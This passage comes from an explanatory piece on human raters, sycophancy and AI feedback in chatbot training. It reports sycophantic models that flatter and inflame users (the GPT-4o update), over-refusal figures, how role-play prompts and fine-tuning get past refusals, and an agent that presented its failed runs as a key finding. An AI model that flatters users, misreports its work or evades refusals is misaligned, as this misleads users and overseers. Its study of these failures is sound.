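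Training on such scores had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often than before.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the increase should happen. Suppose a user states a false belief and the chatbot either agrees with it or corrects it. If p is the share of responses that agree before training, then after perfect reinforcement learning the share is:

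new p = p × A / [p × A + (1 − p) × C]

Here A is the average of exp(r / β) over the responses that agree with the user's false belief, and C is the same average over those that correct the user. The reward model's score is r, and β is the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number.) Sycophancy rises if A is greater than C. A chatbot that almost never agreed with the false belief initially will usually change very little.

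If the penalty is strong, the average scores decide the result. With a weaker penalty, a few responses with very high scores can matter more. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% are so charming that they score 3. Agreement has the lower average score, 0.3, but if the chatbot starts by agreeing half the time, the formula gives:

| β | Share that agree after training |
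|---|---|
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 85% |

A developer who checked only the average score would expect training to reduce sycophancy. In this example, training reduces sycophancy at first, then increases it as the penalty gets weaker.

With a strong penalty, the direction depends on the average score gap between agreement and correction, where each pair's gap is calculated from the raters' vote share, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A few corrections that nearly all raters prefer can therefore outweigh many narrow wins for flattery. If 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, each of those gaps is 0.20. If 95% prefer the correction in the tenth pair, its gap is −2.94. The average is then −0.11, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

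Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training, which no developer has. To test the idea, they took a set of prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer, and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from more samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results.

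Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more, because they may share any mistaken belief in the question. They haven't tested this, but Anthropic's early crowdworkers rated responses to their own messages, and members of the public do the same when they click a thumbs-up.

### Does sycophancy begin with the raters?

Ratings do not seem to be the only cause of sycophancy in chatbots. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with three to eight billion parameters. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it.

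OLMo 3, one of these models, agreed with users' stated opinions 71.6% of the time as a base model, 79.6% after fine-tuning on example answers and 81.8% after training on preferences. The biggest increase, to 93.5%, came in a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't reward approval.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and more weight if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user objected without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answer, while every version with further training changed its answer more often than its base model did.

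Models could learn to defer to professors from ordinary writing, because professors usually do know more about their subject. Giving way when a user objects without giving a reason seems to come from later training, which can include demonstrations as well as comparisons. These models were small, so the balance between the two sources may be different in a commercial chatbot. Still, better ratings probably wouldn't remove sycophancy that a model has already learnt from its other training text.

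### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Human review didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users.

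A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI thought that users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the problem worse in some cases. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

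Before release, the update went through automatic tests, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. The automatic test results looked good, and people in the trial seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model checked for it.

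OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The numbers were less independent of the model's training than they looked, because the trial also counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then do well in a trial that uses the same ratings.

The update reached all users on 25 April. By Sunday, two days later, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised several changes:

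- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can stop a release even if the trial results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy are part of the release process.
- Expert testers' impressions count for more.
- Some updates will first go to users who volunteer to test them.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible aim, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than clicks. Someone may need months to find out that a flattering answer was bad advice, and might never link the resulting problems to the answer.

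The thumbs ratings came from the public, not from paid raters, so the case isn't evidence that paid raters caused the problem. Expert testers came closest to catching it. Giving their doubts more weight in the release process might have avoided it, although it is hard to delay a product over vague unease when every measurement looks fine.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results in the United States. One told a user to add glue to pizza to keep the cheese from sliding off, and another recommended eating rocks. A GlobalLogic rater later told The Guardian that people working on the model weren't very surprised, because they had seen other strange responses that the public probably never saw.

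The rater's remark suggests that raters knew the model could fail in this way. But the rater was speaking after the event, so the remark doesn't show that anyone had predicted these mistakes or warned Google about them. A form for scoring a single response gives raters little opportunity to report a recurring problem.

Better ratings might not have prevented the mistakes either. The advice about glue seems to have come from an old joke on Reddit, and the advice about rocks from a satirical article. Raters can train a model to avoid repeating jokes as fact, but they can't check every page a search might find.

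### Why developers keep filters as well

Chatbots generally keep the ability to give answers they have learnt not to give, so later fine-tuning can bring those answers back. If training on raters' choices has multiplied the odds of a refusal by 16, further training only has to divide them by 16 to restore the old behaviour. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to follow its customers' instructions without arguing might accidentally weaken refusals that it wanted to keep.

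An unusual prompt can get around a refusal without changing the model, because training covers only some of the ways people can ask for something. For instance, an instruction to play a character may outweigh the chatbot's training to refuse, as it did in Anthropic's "4chan mode".

Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement on Sol's, but 850 of every 10,000 attacks would still succeed. A filter that caught 95% of those would reduce the number to about 43. The filter might catch fewer, because a prompt strange enough to get past the chatbot may also get past the filter. OpenAI uses both refusals and filters, and also checks past conversations for misuse.

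A filter has practical advantages over a trained refusal. It doesn't have to be helpful, so a request to play a character has less influence on it. The developer can update it after a new attack without retraining the chatbot, and fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't change the filter. But it also blocks some harmless requests.

Filters protect only the copies of a model that the developer or another careful company runs. Someone who downloads a model such as Llama 3 can leave out the filter and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests.

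## Can AI take over the raters' work?

Software already does part of the raters' work. A reward model, trained on people's comparisons of responses, scores responses that no person has read. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons too, following instructions that people have written.

### Judging by written principles

Anthropic's researchers started with a chatbot that they had trained only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost any request. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how they made it less harmful without asking anyone which responses were harmful:

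1. The chatbot responded to a prompt meant to provoke it. When a prompt asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app.
2. Software told the chatbot to identify anything harmful in its response. It wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Software told it to rewrite the response. The new version advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble.
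4. The software repeated steps 2 and 3 until it had four rewrites, each time picking one of 16 principles at random. Anthropic calls the set of principles a constitution.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the rewrites, along with ordinary helpful responses.
6. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each provoking prompt. Another model chose between them according to a principle, such as picking what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.
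7. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning.

People still supplied much of the data. The reward model learnt from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness as well as 182,831 AI comparisons about harm. Red teamers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and a model wrote the rest.

In step 6, the researchers recorded the probability that the judging model gave to each option. If the judging model gives one response 80%, the reward model learns the same score gap as from raters who split 80 to 20. But the 80% is one model's confidence, so it doesn't show that a fifth of people would disagree. When the judging model wrote out its reasoning first, it gave nearly all the probability to one option every time, and the chatbot learnt to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by limiting the probabilities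 to between 40% and 60%.

The criticisms in step 2 were often wrong. In one example about shoplifting, the fourth criticism was that the response might be too intense for young children, though nobody had mentioned children. The rewrites still helped, and the first one usually removed most of the harmful content.

Crowdworkers judged the finished chatbot less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it almost never dodged a question. The comparison was uneven, though, because the human judgements came from a time when Anthropic simply asked workers about harm, and workers often rewarded evasive responses. For the new tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a response that explained its objection. Human judgements collected under the new instructions might also have produced a better chatbot. Too much training on AI feedback also made the chatbot harsh, or led it to answer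 most provocations with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

A constitution of 16 principles is much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of raters' comparisons, whose combined effect nobody can work out. Anyone can read the principles and object to one. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen theirs ad hoc, and thought a wider group of people should rewrite them.

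### Scoring a response with a checklist

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the model to decide what is harmful. OpenAI tried to reduce that discretion with a written checklist. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some raters had favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. Correcting a mistake like this usually means paying people to label the data again, but a developer using a checklist can change one line instead.

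The researchers wrote short statements that are either true or false of a response, such as that it contains an apology or criticises the user. A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

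Here each φ is a probability and each w is its weight. The table applies a small checklist to the request for a letter in which a dead woman tells her confused husband to sign over the house. The numbers are made up.

| | Weight | Polite refusal | Preachy refusal | The letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the request | +1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Criticises the user | −1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
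| Supplies the letter | −3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Helpfulness score | | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| **Total** | | **1.34** | **0.26** | **−0.90** |

The polite refusal gets 0.50 + 0.98 − 0.05 − (3 × 0.03), or 1.34. On helpfulness alone, the letter would have won easily.

OpenAI's software found the weights from artificial examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses of known quality, such as a perfect refusal and one that gave the user what they asked for. The software then adjusted the weights to reduce this loss for each pair:

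loss = max(0, 1 + total for the worse response − total for the better response)

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least one point higher than the other, as it does for every pair in the table. An ordinary laptop can fit the weights in minutes because there are so few of them.

The scores depend on the grading model's accuracy. Suppose the user calls the letter a scene from a play, and the grader gives "supplies the letter" a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.97. The letter's total rises to 1.41, which is higher than the polite refusal's, so reinforcement learning would make the chatbot more likely to write the letter. Mu and colleagues checked their graders against 518 responses that researchers had labelled by hand. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the next largest 74.8%.

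People labelled only those 518 responses for the checklist. For comparison, OpenAI trained another model on safety ratings from experienced raters, who had scored four responses to each of the same prompts.

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Checklist | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Human ratings produced the safer model, although the checklist gave a better balance. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from public conversations, a Meta filter flagged about 5% of the checklist model's responses and 1% of the human-ratings model's. The human-ratings model's extra refusals might be worth it when users request instructions that could kill people.

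Some of the excess caution also arose because the raters had provided too few examples of needless refusals with low scores. The first model trained on their work refused every harmless request in the test. The researchers corrected the data before the final comparison, but more corrections might have narrowed the difference further.

### Google's comparison of AI and human feedback

Anthropic and OpenAI changed both the judge and the instructions, so their results don't isolate the effect of replacing people. Lee, Phatale and colleagues came closer to doing so in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one reward model on existing human comparisons and another on a model's judgements of the same kind of data, then used each to train a copy of the same small Google model. They showed the judge every pair twice, once in each order, because models can favour whichever response comes first.

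| Human evaluation | Starting model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless responses | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they chose the AI-trained one 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. Both trained models wrote longer responses than the starting model, which can sway evaluators, but the trained models still did better after the researchers adjusted for length.

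The harmlessness result is less convincing than it looks. The human feedback came from Anthropic's early crowdworkers, so the 76% figure reflects that particular dataset and the instructions the workers were given. Evaluators also marked each response only as harmless or harmful, so a chatbot that dodged every question would have scored very well.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of feedback brought no improvement over human feedback alone. In another test, they left out the reward model and had a language model score each response from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful dialogue, the scoring model was the same one that training started from, yet people preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 66% of the time. A model can apparently recognise a better response more reliably than it can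 write one.

These were small models doing fairly simple tasks. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still describes summaries and dialogue as the areas where AI feedback can match human feedback.

A newer comparison involves much harder work, though it concerns written criticism instead of ratings. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI-written reviews of unpublished research with reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge preferred the AI-written reviews in the large majority of cases. So did former journal editors, whose preference is stronger evidence because an AI judge might just like the way AI writes. If models can criticise a research paper this well, they can probably criticise most chatbot responses too.

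### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An AI judge may rate a response highly because it resembles what the judge would have written, or miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. A model that can't do a task well may be a poor judge of whether another model has done it well.

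An earlier round of the same project included a mistake that an AI judge might easily miss. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text for their answers, and in 22% of the runs they returned nothing. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A reader commenting on the online forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* gave a simple explanation of why a copy of the same model might accept an error like this. To check an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question itself, and two copies of one model tend to give the same answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. A separate judge that makes unrelated mistakes 10% of the time would approve about ten of the wrong answers. A copy that repeats the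 chatbot's mistake 80% of the time would approve 80, even with no bias towards its own answers.

Researchers disagree about how often AI judges really favour their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed almost no bias. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a 20-model study by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater ability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse.

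Some apparent favouritism is poor judgement. A model that can't solve a problem may prefer its own wrong answer, but it might equally have preferred another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. With this baseline, the average self-preference of 11 models almost disappeared on a set of mathematics problems, but it remained on a broad multiple-choice test, where most of the models still favoured themselves.

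It is hard to tell whether AI can replace human raters without comparing their judgments. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges ranked medical answers from their own model higher than other judges ranked the same answers. The researchers didn't compare the rankings with doctors', so in some cases the favoured answer may have been the best.

Using several AI judges from different companies should reduce favouritism. It helps less if the companies trained their models on similar text and ratings, because the judges may then make the same mistakes. Human raters share mistakes too. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, rewarded broken web links. But people and models probably make somewhat different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.

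### From choosing responses to writing tests

By 2025, developers were using AI feedback for much more than comparing responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them using the same kind of AI judge to test models. In subjects where no program can check the answer, the judge also scores responses against rubrics, which list what a good response should or shouldn't do. Written rules have also replaced many of the human labels used to build content filters.

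Developers still use human ratings, as Gemini 3 Pro's training data and OpenAI's Project Lily show. The companies don't publish what share of their ratings now comes from models, so outsiders can't tell how quickly that share is changing.

The work left for raters often requires more knowledge. Some Mercor workers already write checklists for grading responses. For the question about the father with dementia, a nurse might give points for suggesting a comforting reply and for explaining that distress can outlast the memory of its cause. The nurse might deduct points for claiming that the father will get over it within minutes. A model could then apply the checklist to thousands of responses, including ones written months later by a new version of the chatbot.

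A rubric can miss what matters, just as Sparrow's rules did. Epoch's best models met 65% of the items on its rubrics in October 2026, but Hong and colleagues still counted the tasks as failed, because a person would have had to find and fix every mistake. They also warn that models may earn their points on the easier items. An expert therefore has to decide which failures, such as recommending a fatal dose of a drug, should fail a response whatever else it gets right.

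Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

People still evaluate AI output when the result has to be credible. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects, and human evaluators compare every result with a professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the test began. An AI judge would have been cheaper, but readers might reasonably have doubted the figure.

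Another new job is checking the AI judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle risks to children, uses a panel of three models as judges and compares their verdicts with human ones. When the models' votes counted equally, the panel's agreement with humans, measured by kappa, was 0.50. Weighting the votes differently raised it to 0.55. Anthropic's human reviewers reached the same level of agreement with each other on red-teaming attacks, though the tasks were different. Among models judging alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed least with people.

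Having people check a small random sample of responses is enough to measure quite well how often an AI judge agrees with them overall. If they agree on 90% of 400 responses, the true rate is probably within about three percentage points of that. But the same sample is almost useless for assessing rare dangers. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 67% chance that the 400 contain none. Auditors therefore also need to search deliberately for harmful responses, for example among those on which two AI judges disagree.

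Developers can also use the human sample to correct the AI's results. The 2026 review mentions new methods for combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. To take a simple version, suppose an AI judge picks the warmer of two responses in 60% of 100,000 pairs. On a sample that people also judge, the AI picks the warmer response 61% of the time and people pick it 53% of the time. The AI seems to pick the warmer response eight points too often, so the better estimate for the whole set is 52%. This corrects the average but doesn't show which individual choices were wrong.

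### Were Google's raters training their replacement?

In September 2025, Wired reported on internal documents from GlobalLogic, Google's vendor. According to Slashdot's summary, the company seemed to be using raters to train an automatic rating system intended to replace the raters. Business Standard also reported that workers feared "they are being set up to replace themselves".

The documents are better evidence than the workers' fears, but they show at most an intention. They don't show that the system worked or that it caused that year's layoffs. Google could also have cut the number of raters because it wanted different skills or cheaper suppliers.

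In a sense, raters have been training automatic raters since the first reward models. Developers used to need new human comparisons whenever the chatbot or the guidelines changed, which kept raters employed. They need far fewer if a model can read the new guidelines and apply them. Comparisons of everyday responses are probably the easiest work to automate, and a generalist who loses that job can't easily move to specialist work such as writing rubrics for cancer treatment.

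### Less harmful reading, fewer human checks

Bai and colleagues hoped that AI feedback would spare people the "rather unsavory work" of provoking chatbots. That would help raters, who would not need to read 150 descriptions of abuse in a shift if a model could label most of them correctly.

Raters who stay on as auditors may benefit less, because they see mostly the cases that software flags as suspicious. When OpenAI selected texts in this way for its 2022 filter, unwanted ones were more than ten times as common as in a random sample. A smaller team could therefore face a much more distressing queue, and would need shorter shifts and better support than the raters it replaced. The other raters would be spared the material but lose the income, as happened to most of the Sama workers when their contract ended early.

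Bai and colleagues also warned that their method makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed. People notice things that nobody thought to put in a rubric, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. An AI judge with the same tendency to flatter might have approved that version.

Keeping some independent human checks would not cost much. If an AI label costs a tenth as much as a human one, a developer could pay experts three times the usual rate to recheck one label in 20 and still spend a quarter of what it spent when humans did all the labeling.
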